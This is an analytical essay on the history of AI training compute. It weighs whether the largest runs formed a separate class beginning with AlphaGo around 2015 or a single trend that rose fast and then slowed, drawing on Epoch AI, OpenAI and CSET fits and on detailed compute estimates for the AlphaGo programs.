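The compute record also jumped at least 300-fold around 2015, or 30-fold after a generous allowance for ordinary growth. Among 20 systems drawn from a single bell curve with a spread of 1.35 OOMs, the largest typically has about four times the compute of the second largest. A 30-fold lead would occur about one time in twelve, and a 300-fold lead about one time in a hundred. A single spread could therefore produce such a jump, but only with some luck. However, compute need not follow a bell curve exactly. If extreme projects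 are more common than a bell curve predicts, as is often true of spending, large jumps are less surprising.

### Tests that could separate the two views

A more direct test would not require anyone to choose a threshold at all. Statisticians often compare a single distribution with a two-component mixture, which is the sum of two bell curves:

density of x = w × N(μ₁, σ₁) + (1 − w) × N(μ₂, σ₂)

Here x is a system's log compute relative to the trend, w is the share of systems in one group, and each N is a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ. A computer finds the values of w, μ and σ that make the observed data most probable, so the researcher no longer has to decide which systems belong in which group. The fitted values also give the size of each group and how far apart the groups are.

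A mixture will always fit at least as well as one curve, because it has five adjustable numbers instead of two. One way to correct for this is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L)

Here k is the number of adjustable values, n is the number of systems, and L is the probability of the data under the best fit. The model with the lower score is preferred. With 83 systems, the mixture's three extra values add 13.3 points to its score, so it would have to make the data about 750 times more probable to score lower than a single curve. A safer test is to simulate many datasets from a single curve and count how often a mixture improves the fit by as much as it did on the real data. Even if the mixture clearly fit better, that would not prove there are two groups, because two bell curves can also fit one lopsided distribution better than a single bell curve can.

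An ordinary regression line follows the average, but quantile regression can fit a line to the median or to the level that 90% of systems fall below. To find the 90% line, the analyst penalises each point above the line nine times as heavily as a point the same distance below it, which pushes the line up until only about a tenth of the points remain above. If there was a single spread of constant width, the median and the 90% line should run parallel. If the spread was narrowing, they would converge steadily. But if a new class of projects appeared in late 2015, the 90% line should jump then, while the median carried on much as before.

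The main obstacle is the shortage of early data. Only about two of the 20 systems from 2010 to 2016 lie above the 90% line, so a jump in that line could depend on one or two papers. Epoch AI has since built a larger database, which would help as long as its coverage of small and large systems did not change at different times.

No published study appears to have run either test on training compute. In its 2024 update, Epoch AI compared several trend lines for notable models from 2010 to May 2024. A single straight line had the best BIC score, but a line with a sudden jump beat it 46% of the time when Epoch AI resampled the data. The best date for a jump was December 2018, with a range from April 2013 to October 2023, so the data hardly constrain the date. This comparison tests whether the average trend changed over time, but a separate class could appear at the top without moving the average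 much.

### A gap in the number of parameters

The nearest published test concerns model size. A few months after their 2022 paper on compute, the same six researchers returned to the question of separate groups in *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022). They noticed that many recent language models had fewer than 20 billion parameters and many had more than 70 billion, but very few were in between.

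To test whether chance could explain the gap, the researchers fitted a single exponential trend, with bell-curve scatter on the logarithmic scale, to 238 models. They then generated 238 artificial models on the same dates and measured the widest gap with at least ten models on each side, repeating this 10,000 times. Looking for the widest gap anywhere in each run made some allowance for their having seen the real gap before they tested it. They put the probability of a gap as wide as the real one at around one in 100,000. Ten thousand runs are too few to measure such a small probability directly, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

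The result is weaker within particular fields. Among the 71 language models alone, the probability was 0.02, and among the mixed group of other systems it was 0.23, which is no evidence of a gap. The assumption of one steady trend is also doubtful, because Villalobos and colleagues found that growth in model size sped up from 0.1 to 0.9 OOMs a year around 2018. Their test shows that a single steady trend with bell-curve scatter fits badly, and the acceleration could be part of the reason. They also warned that splitting a small sample by both date and size risked overfitting.

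A gap in parameters also doesn't imply an equal gap in compute, which depends on how much data a model processes as well. Villalobos and colleagues found only a small compute gap, and only among language models. For example, PanGu-α and HyperCLOVA are both above the parameter gap but were on Sevilla's list of borderline cases for compute. The first language model above the parameter gap was GPT-3 in 2020, more than four years after AlphaGo. By 2022 the gap had narrowed from one order of magnitude to 0.54, and the researchers expected it to disappear within a couple of years.

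Under their preferred explanation, a separate group could still form. GPT-3 was ten times larger than any earlier language model. Anyone who wanted to beat it at generating text had to build something bigger or find a better method, and most of the smaller models that followed did something else, such as generating Arabic text or introducing a new technique. One unusually large project could therefore split a field whose models had formed a single spread. But the researchers noted that this should happen after every big jump, and that no gap had opened after Word2vec, an earlier language system that was also ten times larger than its predecessors.

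Another possible cause was engineering. Developers could train a model of up to about 20 billion parameters on one machine with several chips. Beyond that they had to divide it between machines, which took a lot of work, so a model only slightly above the limit offered little benefit for the effort. The developers the researchers contacted did not mention this as a major factor in their decisions.

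### The same rule before 2015

The simplest test would be to apply the Z-score rule to the years before 2015 as well. If the 20 systems from 2010 to 2016 followed a single bell curve, four or five of them should score above 0.76. The gap between the systems above the threshold and the rest should be much larger after 2015 than before if AlphaGo began a new class, and about the same in both periods if there was only ever one spread.

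The published fits allow a rough version of this comparison. From 2010 to 2016, compute doubled every 5.3 months and the fitted line had an R² of 0.55, which implies a spread of about 1.1 OOMs by the same method as before. A single bell curve of that width would put the two parts 1.8 OOMs apart, compared with 2.3 OOMs after 2016. The spread widened from 1.1 to 1.35 OOMs, as one would expect if some very large projects had joined the field, but chance could easily produce an increase of that size because the earlier figure comes from only 20 systems.

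Epoch AI has since applied its earlier definition of "large-scale" to a longer period. A footnote to its 2024 update gives the growth in these systems' training compute as 3.7x a year between 2010 and May 2024 (90% interval 3.4x to 4.0x). The definition therefore picks out large-scale systems from before 2015 too, as Biderman's objection implies it should. These systems, at the top of the distribution, also grew at nearly the same rate as all notable models, which grew by 4.1x a year (interval 3.7x to 4.6x).

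That is what a single spread would look like, and it contrasts with the growth of 2.3x a year that Sevilla and colleagues had found for large-scale systems from late 2015 to 2022. But an average over the whole period can hide a break. If the largest systems pulled away quickly around 2015 and then grew more slowly than the rest, their average growth rate could still be close to that of the other systems. Epoch AI's result shows that the rule can work without a new class. It leaves open whether one appeared, because Epoch AI did not report how far above the other systems the group lay before and after 2015.

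## The view that the largest runs follow one trend that rose fast and then slowed

Growth averaging 3.7x a year could be steady, or it could be fast at first and then slower. Some analysts think the largest training runs followed the second pattern, forming a single trend that rose very fast until 2017 or 2018 and more slowly afterwards. In their view, AlphaGo was part of the fast rise, and no separate trend began in 2015.

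The simplest evidence for this view comes from Lyzhov, who added seven newer systems to OpenAI's data and found that the record for training compute barely rose between 2018 and 2021. At the rate of growth from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-3, the record would take more than four years to double.

A single large enough system would have put the record back on trend, and AlphaStar was the obvious candidate. An earlier calculation on LessWrong had put its training compute at 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly on OpenAI's line, by assuming that DeepMind trained 600 agents for 14 days on 16 chips each. Lyzhov thought this misread DeepMind's blog post, in which the 14 days seemed to cover all the agents together. He instead used DeepMind's later paper in *Nature*, which describes 12 agents training for 44 days on 32 chips each, and got 2 × 10²³ FLOP. A reader then pointed out that he had confused single chips with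 whole boards, and the estimate fell to 6 × 10²². Only the highest estimate, 40 times the lowest, would have put the record back on trend, and the details in *Nature* don't support it.

However, the record could have stalled only because AlphaGo Zero was exceptionally large. Finding out whether large runs in general slowed down requires looking at a group of them.

### Both readings in the 2022 paper

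Sevilla and colleagues did this in an appendix that compares their results with OpenAI's. They divided their data at December 2017, when DeepMind published AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess and shogi. These are the doubling times in months, with 95% intervals and the number of systems:

| Systems | September 2012 to December 2017 | December 2017 to February 2022 | Whole period |
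|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.7 (2.8 to 6.2), 31 systems | 4.5 (3.3 to 7.1), 62 systems | 5.7 (4.9 to 6.8), 93 systems |
| Regular-scale | 4.5 (3.2 to 7.8), 24 systems | 4.2 (3.1 to 6.0), 47 systems | 5.7 (5.0 to 6.8), 72 systems |
| Large-scale (from September 2015) | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.5), 7 systems | 8.7 (5.4 to 14.6), 15 systems | 10.7 (7.8 to 27.2), 19 systems |

The large-scale counts do not add up, and the paper does not explain why.

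Sevilla and colleagues offer two interpretations. The first, which uses only the top row, is that there was a single trend, with a doubling time of about four months until the end of 2017 and about five months afterwards. On this reading, OpenAI measured the fast part, while a fit to the whole decade combines both parts. The second is their two-trend account, which uses the other two rows.

The top row is weak evidence of a slowdown, because the change from 3.7 to 4.5 months is small and the intervals overlap almost completely. The bottom row shows a much bigger change. Large-scale systems grew 16x a year up to the end of 2017 and 2.6x a year afterwards, and the two intervals do not overlap.

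The 10.7-month doubling time for the whole large-scale group is longer than the doubling time for either half, which is a problem for the idea of one steady separate trend. The group's compute rose steeply, fell back and then rose again more slowly, so a single line through all of it is flatter than the line for either part. The line for 2015 to 2017 ends at 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and the line for the following years starts 30 times lower, at 1 × 10²² FLOP. AlphaGo Zero was near the top of the first line, and most of the large-scale systems that came next were much smaller. At least four of the first seven systems were versions of AlphaGo, so the early pace may be largely that of one project.

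A single trend that rose fast and then slowed doesn't include a drop either, so it doesn't fit these systems neatly. But if there were two trends, the upper one must have changed course after about two years.

Sevilla and colleagues still preferred two trends, partly because companies were funding the largest runs and partly because Lyzhov had found that a single trend did not predict developments after 2017.

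The argument about prediction is weaker than it looks. Lyzhov refuted a single trend that never slows, but the rejected interpretation includes a slowdown and also fits the later years. The split would not have helped forecasters much at the time either. A forecaster who recognised the large-scale group in December 2017 and extended its three-month doubling time would have predicted about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP for February 2022, some 50,000 times the level that the group's fitted line reached. The forecaster would have done well only with ordinary systems, whose growth continued.

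### How far back the steep climb goes

If the largest runs followed a single trend, AlphaGo should lie on the continuation of the runs before it. One number in the appendix seems to confirm this, although the paper does not comment on it. The table gives the line for the first seven large-scale systems a starting level of 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. This matches the line's level in September 2012, the month of AlexNet. It cannot be the level in September 2015, because a line that doubles every three months and ends at 3 × 10²³ FLOP in December 2017 would have been at about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP then. So the line through the largest systems of 2015 to 2017, extended back three years, comes within a factor of three of the 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP that AlexNet used.

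Some luck went into this. Within the interval for the doubling time, the projected level for 2012 moves by nearly three orders of magnitude. It is safer to look at systems from the years in between, and the worked examples in OpenAI's 2018 analysis include several:

| System | Date | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (images) | September 2012 | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| VGG (images) | September 2014 | 9 × 10¹⁸ |
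| Deep Speech 2 (speech) | December 2015 | 2 to 3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Xception (images) | October 2016 | 5 × 10²⁰ |
| Neural Architecture Search (design of networks) | November 2016 | 2 to 3 × 10²¹ |

Between AlexNet and VGG, compute doubled about every six months, no faster than in the field as a whole. Compute also grew no faster than that among the pre-2016 record-setting systems that Sevilla and colleagues identified. Between VGG and Neural Architecture Search, it doubled roughly every three months, and most of that growth came in 2016. The very fast rise therefore seems to have started around 2015, three years after OpenAI's starting point.

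None of the later examples is an AlphaGo program, so they also help show what other developers were doing. If those developers had simply joined a new class of training runs hundreds of times above the ordinary level, their biggest systems should have skipped the sizes in between. Instead, Deep Speech 2 and Xception fall in that range. Five examples chosen to illustrate a method cannot settle the matter, but they look more like a rapid increase through intermediate sizes than a sudden jump.

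A single trend in the largest runs needs three phases: ordinary growth until about 2015, a very steep climb for two or three years, and slower growth after that. Sevilla and colleagues proposed something similar, in which the largest runs also reach a much higher level of compute between 2015 and 2017. The two accounts differ over whether AlphaGo started a separate class of runs at that level or the existing trend rose to it.

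### Lohn's kinked line

In January 2022 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that a slowdown in AI's use of compute might already have begun. In *Scaling AI*, Lohn (2023) tested this idea for CSET with a newer version of the dataset behind the 2022 paper. He kept only systems that used at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder, then compared a straight line with a line that could change slope once.

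The kinked line's BIC score was 32 points better than the straight line's, and Lohn counts a difference of 5 to 10 as strong evidence. Using another criterion with a similar penalty for extra adjustable values, he put the chance that the straight line was better at one in 50 million. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* describes steep growth through most of the 2010s and slower growth at the start of the 2020s, while Epoch AI places the slowdown Lohn found after around 2017.

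The odds are less decisive than they sound because they compare only two lines. Lohn did not test a jump or two separate groups, and either might also fit much better than a straight line.

His selection rule can also make a single outlier look like a change in the trend. Before the big AlphaGo programs, a modest system could come within 10% of the record. AlphaGo Zero then raised the threshold to about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and systems below it dropped out of the sample. The training compute of the selected systems therefore jumps around 2017, and the threshold stays nearly level until a system sets a much higher record. Epoch AI also considers this rule more sensitive to outliers than a top-ten rule.

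Lohn found further signs of a slowdown in OpenAI's GPT series. About 250 days passed between the first and second models, 500 between the second and third, and 1,000 between the third and fourth. But longer waits show slower growth only if the increase in scale from one model to the next stays the same, and a company can wait longer and make a larger increase.

He thought diminishing returns were the likely cause. From OpenAI's results for GPT-4, he calculated that increasing a training budget from $10 million to $100 million would raise the success rate on a set of programming problems from about 64% to 74%. This could well make a company hesitate in 2023, but it is harder to see how it could have slowed anyone in 2018, when nobody had such results.

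Lohn also warned that the trend for all models might be rising more smoothly, at a lower level, and that testing this would require a dataset representative of all models. His result is therefore compatible with an overall trend that never slowed.

### Epoch AI's running top ten

In its 2024 update, Epoch AI repeated the test on its top-ten frontier models, a sample that depends less on the current record. It left AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero out of its preferred analysis because they make the slowdown look sharper.

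Epoch AI fitted four shapes to the data from 2010 to May 2024: a straight line, a kinked line, a line with a jump and possibly a new slope after it, and a hyperbolic curve, on which the growth rate keeps rising. For the two shapes with a break, it chose the date with the best BIC score among those that left at least ten systems on each side.

| Shape | BIC (lower is better) | Prediction error | Date of break | Growth a year (after any break) |
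|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 222.4 | 0.53 | none | 5.3x (4.9x to 5.7x) |
| Kinked | 201.5 | 0.51 | January 2018 (October 2016 to August 2019) | 4.2x (3.6x to 4.9x) |
| Jump | 203.2 | 0.54 | August 2018 (September 2014 to June 2020) | 4.8x (3.8x to 6.0x) |
| Hyperbolic | 261.6 | 0.76 | none | not constant |

Both shapes with a break beat the straight line in all 1,000 resamples, which is strong evidence that one constant growth rate does not describe the frontier. The result does not depend on using a list of ten, since a line with a jump also beat a straight one for most list sizes between 5 and 20.

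The type of break is much less certain. The kinked line fits better than the line with a jump by only 1.7 points, a difference that would be insignificant on Lohn's scale. With a kink, growth slowed to 4.2x a year, whereas with a jump, later growth was 4.8x. The interval around 4.8x comfortably includes the straight line's 5.3x, so in that case the rate may hardly have changed. The jump could have come at almost any time between late 2014 and mid-2020, a range that includes AlphaGo.

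The prediction errors are another reason for caution. Epoch AI fitted each shape to nine tenths of the systems, used it to predict the remaining tenth, and repeated this until it had predicted every system once. The jump slightly increased the error, and the kink barely reduced it. The kink in the frontier therefore only just meets the standard Epoch AI applied when it analysed Google DeepMind's largest models separately. For those models, a break in January 2018 again had the better BIC but did not improve the prediction error, so Epoch AI kept the straight line.

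A running top ten could exaggerate early growth because the database contains few systems from the early 2010s. A fairly ordinary system could make the list then, while a recent one must be exceptional. If this effect were large, a top 20 should have grown clearly faster than a top five, because the longer list includes more ordinary systems at the start. But the top 20 grew 5.4x a year and the top five 5.3x, so the bias is probably small.

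Epoch AI found no such reliable break among notable models as a whole. The kinked line that fit them best became steeper after its break, rising 5.5x a year, so the slowdown seems to have happened only among the largest runs.

The frontier could therefore have pulled away from the field gradually until 2018 and then stayed about the same distance ahead. Epoch AI's averages imply that training compute grew about 6.5x a year for frontier models before 2018, against 4.1x for all notable models. Over eight years, that difference would produce a gap of about 40-fold, or 1.6 OOMs, which is well within the range that Sevilla and colleagues reported. However, the timing is hard to reconcile with the early record-setters, which show no sign of pulling away before 2015.

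### Catching up with the available hardware

Epoch AI suggests, though it says it is not confident, that the slowdown can be explained by what it calls a compute overhang. For most of the 2010s, experiments were small compared with the hardware available to developers. Once developers saw that bigger networks worked better, they could scale up training runs quickly by using more of the existing chips. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer to obtain.

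OpenAI's account of the hardware fits the fast rise. From 2012 to 2014, most of the results it studied used one to eight graphics processors, because few groups had the infrastructure to train on more. From 2014 to 2016, the large-scale results used 10 to 100. After that, new methods and specialised chips raised the limit again.

The slowdown should then show up mainly in the number of chips, and a rough comparison suggests that it did. The comparison uses AlexNet and Neural Architecture Search for the early years, and Epoch AI's breakdown of the growth of frontier runs since 2018 for the later ones.

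| Source of growth | AlexNet, 2012 | Neural Architecture Search, 2016 | Growth a year, 2012 to 2016 | Growth a year since 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 2 | 800 | 4.2x | 1.7x |
| Length of training | 5.5 days | 28 days | 1.5x | 1.5x |
| Peak speed per chip (trillion operations a second) | 1.58 | 4.2 | 1.3x | 1.4x |

Training time and chip speed grew at about the same rates in both periods, so nearly all the difference in growth came from the number of chips. The early figures come from only two systems, and Neural Architecture Search was unusually easy to spread over many chips because it trained 12,800 separate small networks. Still, the overhang explanation predicts this pattern.

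The threshold of 10²² FLOP is harder to defend. A four-week run of that size would have needed a dedicated cluster of about 3,000 of the chips used for Neural Architecture Search, but only about 125 of Nvidia's V100s, which came out in 2017. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* also puts the change later, when developers who could once build frontier models by renting small amounts of compute had to buy tens of thousands of chips by the 2020s. A shortage of big clusters may have slowed the largest runs, but it doesn't obviously explain a break at the start of 2018.

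OpenAI's account also suggests a reason for the steep phase that does not involve clusters. Between 2014 and 2016, developers could use more chips than before, but splitting each batch of training examples among them brought diminishing returns, so there was little point in much larger runs. New approaches then removed this limit for some kinds of work, including the search for network designs and the self-play behind AlphaGo Zero. Those projects could use hundreds or thousands of chips, while others could not yet do so. This would produce a rapid rise in the compute used by a few systems around 2016, even if no company had become more willing to spend.

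### Whether a slowdown rules out a new class

A slowdown in 2018 is compatible with a new class in 2015. A new class can even make the top ten appear to slow down when neither group's growth has slowed. Suppose that ordinary large systems grow 4x a year, and that in 2015 a few companies start a second group, 100 times larger, which also grows 4x a year. The ten largest systems are all ordinary at the start of 2014 and all from the new group by the start of 2019. Over those five years, the size of the systems in the top ten rises by 4⁵ × 100, or about 100,000-fold, an average of 10x a year. After that it rises 4x a year. An analyst who allowed for only one break could easily conclude that the frontier had risen fast and then slowed.

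If a separate class of large-scale systems began in 2015, the break would come roughly when that class filled the list and ordinary systems could no longer get in. Sevilla and colleagues count seven large-scale systems up to December 2017 and 15 in the next 50 months. At an even pace, the tenth would have filled the list around autumn 2018, or around spring 2019 without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Both dates are within Epoch AI's intervals, though its larger database may contain other systems that would have filled the list sooner. Epoch AI's break is therefore about where we would expect it if such a class existed.

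This does not show that there was such a class, since a single frontier that slowed would produce the same result. The large-scale group's own doubling time also lengthened from 3.0 months to 8.7, which the example with two steady trends cannot explain. Someone who accepts both the class and this slowdown has to explain why the class appeared and why its growth slowed so soon.

The overhang explanation is consistent with regular-scale systems continuing to grow while the largest runs slowed, although this pattern might seem to favour two trends. If the obstacle lies at around 10²² FLOP, only systems of that size should slow down, and the fitted line for regular-scale systems did not reach that size until the second half of 2021. The data of Sevilla and colleagues end a few months later, too soon to show whether these systems would slow down at the same point.

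An obstacle of that kind could also split one group of training runs into two, because developers with large clusters would get past it and the rest would not. The separation would then be real, but it would date from about 2018, and access to hardware would have caused it, not the decision to build AlphaGo.

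## How much of the pattern rests on the AlphaGo systems

AlphaGo matters to all of these accounts because it gives the proposed class its starting date, forms the top of the steep climb before 2018, and set the record that then stood for years. But DeepMind built several AlphaGo programs, and the largest took several hundred times as much training compute as the smallest, so it matters a lot which one an argument depends on.

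### The five programs

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind distinguish four versions of AlphaGo: Fan, Lee, Master and Zero. AlphaGo Fan had one network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. It learned first from the moves of human experts and then from games against itself (self-play). AlphaGo Lee was similar, but its networks were larger and trained for longer.

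AlphaGo Master introduced a new kind of self-play that needed much more compute, though it still started from human games. AlphaGo Zero used the same method but started from random play, given only the rules. AlphaZero followed two months later with a more general version of the method.

| Program | Date | Known for | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | Beating the European champion Fan Hui | 6 × 10²⁰ to 1 × 10²¹ | Fitted trend lines |
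| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | Beating Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles | About 2 × 10²¹ | Fitted trend line |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | Winning 60 online games against top professionals | About 1.5 × 10²³ | Half of AlphaGo Zero |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | Learning without human games | 2 to 3 × 10²³ | Counting operations |
| AlphaZero | December 2017 | Learning three games with one method | 2 to 3 × 10²² | Chip time |

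The figures for AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee are the least direct. The steep line through the first seven large-scale systems passes through about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP in September 2015 and 2 × 10²¹ the following March. The line that Sevilla and colleagues fitted to record-setting systems, excluding AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, starts at a similar level, 1 × 10²¹. The figure for either Fan or Lee could still be several times too high or too low.

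### How large the first step was

AlphaGo Fan used 20 to 50 times as much compute as Deep Speech 2 and 60 to 100 times as much as ResNet-152, two well-known systems from December 2015. Deep Speech 2, the speech recogniser in OpenAI's examples, took 2 to 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. ResNet-152, an image network from Microsoft, needs about 11 billion multiply-and-add pairs per image, and its developers ran roughly 150 million images through it, counting repeats. The counting formula gives about 1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for its training.

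That lead is large, but at 1.3 to 2 OOMs it is smaller than the 3.1 OOMs between the two fitted lines at the start of 2016. Part of the difference arises because the lower line follows the average system, while the two systems used for comparison were among the larger ones. AlphaGo Fan was 2.3 to 2.5 OOMs above the average, which was about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

The rest comes from the upper line, which starts at 4 × 10²¹ FLOP. On these estimates, neither AlphaGo Fan nor AlphaGo Lee reached that level, so the gap between the lines was widest when no AlphaGo program had yet reached the upper one. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which came a year or two later, helped raise the early end of that line.

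AlphaGo Fan alone would not be strong evidence of a new class. If systems from 2010 to 2016 had a standard deviation of about 1.1 orders of magnitude, as the line fitted to them implies, Fan was 2.1 to 2.3 standard deviations above the average. The largest of 20 systems drawn from a single normal distribution is typically about 1.9 standard deviations above the average.

### Why self-play uses so much compute

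AlphaGo Zero's network takes in a Go position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. When it simply played its most probable move, it was slightly weaker than AlphaGo Fan. With search it was far stronger than any earlier program, and DeepMind used that difference to train it:

1. To choose a move, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each one follows promising moves from the current position until it reaches a position it has not yet examined, and runs the network once on that position.
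2. The program then picks a move, favouring those that the simulations visited most often. It stores the visit counts as a target for the network, because the search usually finds better moves than the network does alone.
3. At the end of the game, it also stores the winner with every position.
4. Other processors draw positions at random from the latest 500,000 games and adjust the network so that it predicts the search results and the winners more accurately. When a new version beats the current best one clearly enough, it takes over and plays the next games.

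Each position therefore takes 1,600 forward passes to produce. Learning from it once takes the equivalent of only three.

Silver and colleagues report enough detail about AlphaGo Zero's final 40-day run to estimate both parts. The program played 29 million games. At an assumed 200 moves a game, that is 5.8 billion positions and 9.3 trillion forward passes. The network had 40 blocks, each with two layers of 256 filters, so one pass over the 19 × 19 board took about 3.4 × 10¹⁰ operations. The two totals are:

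playing ≈ 9.3 × 10¹² passes × 3.4 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP

learning ≈ 3.1 million batches × 2,048 positions × 3 × 3.4 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP

Playing took nearly 500 times as much compute as learning, so learning accounts for only about 0.2% of the total. DeepMind also played 400 test games after every 1,000 updates to check whether the new network was better, but these games add only about 4%.

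AlphaZero's hardware shows the same imbalance. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that 5,000 of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) generated games, while 64 newer ones trained the networks.

### How uncertain the figures for Master and Zero are

The least certain input to the AlphaGo Zero estimate is the length of a game. The total would be 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP at 150 moves and 4 × 10²³ FLOP at 250 moves.

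The hardware method gives a compatible answer. Each search took about 0.4 seconds, so the 29 million games needed about 2.3 billion seconds of machine time, or roughly 670 machines running for 40 days. DeepMind did not say which machines it used for self-play. If each machine had four first-generation TPUs, each with a peak speed of 92 trillion operations a second, self-play would have taken about 3 × 10²³ FLOP at 33% utilisation or 9 × 10²² at 10%.

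People often confuse the hardware that played the matches with the hardware that did the training. Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help*, for example, contrasted AlphaGo Zero's four processing units with its predecessor's 48, and described 4.9 million training games over three days. Those games came from a shorter run with a smaller network. Even so, at 0.4 seconds a move, one four-chip machine would have needed about 12 years to play them.

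The magazine also quoted David Silver, who led the work, as saying that AlphaGo Zero showed that algorithms matter much more than computation. This makes sense for playing a match, where the new program beat the old one with a twelfth as many chips. But it gives the wrong impression of the training, since even the three-day run took about 3 × 10²² FLOP by the same counting method, and the 40-day run took about twelve times that.

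AlphaGo Master's training compute is harder to estimate because DeepMind never published the number of games it played in training. Master used the same network design, learning method and search as AlphaGo Zero. In a footnote to the AlphaZero paper, Silver and colleagues write that Master and Zero "were ultimately trained for 100 times this length of time", referring to the eight hours AlphaZero took to overtake AlphaGo Lee. Each run therefore lasted about 33 days, which roughly agrees with the 40 days reported for AlphaGo Zero. Similar lengths suggest similar compute only if the two programs used about the same number of chips.

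AlphaZero took eight hours to complete 165,000 of its 700,000 updates in Go, so the full run lasted about 34 hours. With 5,000 chips running at a third of their peak speed, that run would have taken 2 × 10²² FLOP, or 3 × 10²² including the separate runs for chess and shogi.

Errors of a factor of two make little difference to the size of the AlphaGo programs' lead, but they can change how long a record lasted. By Lyzhov's estimates, AlphaGo Zero lost its record to GPT-3 in May 2020. In the spreadsheet behind the 2022 paper, AlphaGo Zero used slightly more training compute than GPT-3, and its record stood until August 2021. The record therefore lasted either 31 or 46 months, depending on a difference between estimates that is well within the margin of error.

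### Whether self-play is the same quantity

Sevilla and colleagues count the operations spent on playing as well as those spent on learning, since both belong to the final training run. This is the right choice if the question is whether companies began much bigger projects in 2015. Playing runs on similar chips to learning and also uses electricity, and DeepMind had to pay for the games whether or not they directly changed the network.

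The comparison is less fair if compute is used to measure how much a system learned or how large its network was. DeepMind had to use compute to generate its training data, and the total includes that compute, whereas a developer training a language model can use text that already exists on the internet. AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3 took about the same amount of training compute, even though GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, nearly 4,000 times as many as AlphaGo Zero's 47 million or so.

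If we counted only the compute used for learning, the record-holder, AlphaGo Zero, would come to 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, close to Xception, the image network from 2016. The average system used about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in October 2017, according to the fitted line for all systems. With the spread of 1.35 OOMs estimated earlier, AlphaGo Zero would have a Z-score of around 0.6, just under the threshold for a large-scale system.

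The operations may also differ. First-generation TPUs, which generated AlphaZero's games, worked mainly with 8-bit integers, which take less work to process than the floating-point numbers normally used in training. Epoch AI's estimation rules include integer operations for older models where those are the relevant ones, and make no adjustment for precision. A self-play total can therefore include many 8-bit operations, each counted the same as a floating-point operation.

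### The off-trend objection

In 2022 a reader on LessWrong objected that the AlphaGo models played a huge role in the supposed large-scale trend. In the researchers' spreadsheet, AlphaGo Master used 22 times as much compute as any earlier system, and within the year AlphaGo Zero used twice as much as Master. No system overtook Zero for almost four years. By late 2021 five had, all language models, and the largest, Megatron-Turing NLG from Microsoft and Nvidia, used four times as much compute as Zero. The reader thought Master and Zero were outliers even among large-scale systems, because DeepMind had been more willing to devote compute to AlphaGo than anyone had been for any other model.

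The objection also helps explain why OpenAI and Sevilla and colleagues found such different growth rates. When OpenAI drew its trend line in 2018, AlphaGo Zero was near the end and made the line steeper. By 2022, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero were in the first half of the large-scale period, where they make the line less steep. A growth forecast that included them would have been too high in 2018 and perhaps too low in 2022.

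OpenAI's 300,000-fold rise also ends at AlphaGo Zero. The rise from AlexNet to AlphaZero, using the higher of AlphaZero's two compute estimates, is about 60,000-fold, which implies a doubling time of four months instead of 3.4. The two outliers therefore exaggerated the growth, but it was very fast even without them.

Sevilla replied that he was personally sympathetic to treating both systems as off-trend. He said including them did not change the central estimate of the large-scale group's growth but made it much noisier.

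### The fits with and without them

The clearest comparisons concern the record-setting systems in the 2022 paper and the running top ten that Epoch AI analysed in 2024:

| Fit | With Master and Zero | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Record-setting systems, 2016 to 2022 | 7 systems | 9 systems |
| Doubling time of the record | 8.5 months | 7.5 months |
| R² of the record's line | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| Top ten, straight line from 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x a year | 5.3x a year |
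| Top ten, kinked line, growth after the break | 3.3x a year (2.8x to 4.1x) | 4.2x a year (3.6x to 4.9x) |
| Top ten, line with a jump, growth after the break | 4.4x a year (3.7x to 5.3x) | 4.8x a year (3.8x to 6.0x) |

Removing AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero increases the number of record-setters because AlphaGo Zero's record was so high. Without those two, four other systems would have broken the record.

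Removing both AlphaGo systems changes the record's doubling time by only a month, but the trend line fits much better. The 95% interval for growth narrows from about 2x to 40x a year to about 2x to 4x. The record then appears to rise fairly steadily at about its old pace.

In the text of their 2022 paper, Sevilla and colleagues write that the record doubled about once a year with Master and Zero included, which differs from the figure in their table. The table is more likely to be right, because its fitted line rises 250-fold between 2016 and 2022, while one doubling a year would give a rise of only about 64-fold.

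For the top ten, the effect of removing AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero depends on the shape of the fitted line. Epoch AI's recent growth rate of 3.3x, which includes both systems, comes from a kinked line. A line with a jump has a better BIC score for this sample, by about six points. It gives 4.4x with both systems and 4.8x without them, so removing them changes the growth rate little if the line is allowed to jump.

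AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero matter more to the evidence that there was a break. With both included, the kinked line's BIC score is 38 points better than the straight line's, and the jump's is 44 points better. Without them, the advantages fall to 21 and 19. The difference is clearer in the prediction error, which a break reduces from 0.74 to 0.63 or 0.60 when the two systems are in the sample but hardly changes when they are out. Much of the evidence for a sudden slowdown in 2018 therefore comes from these two systems being unusual.

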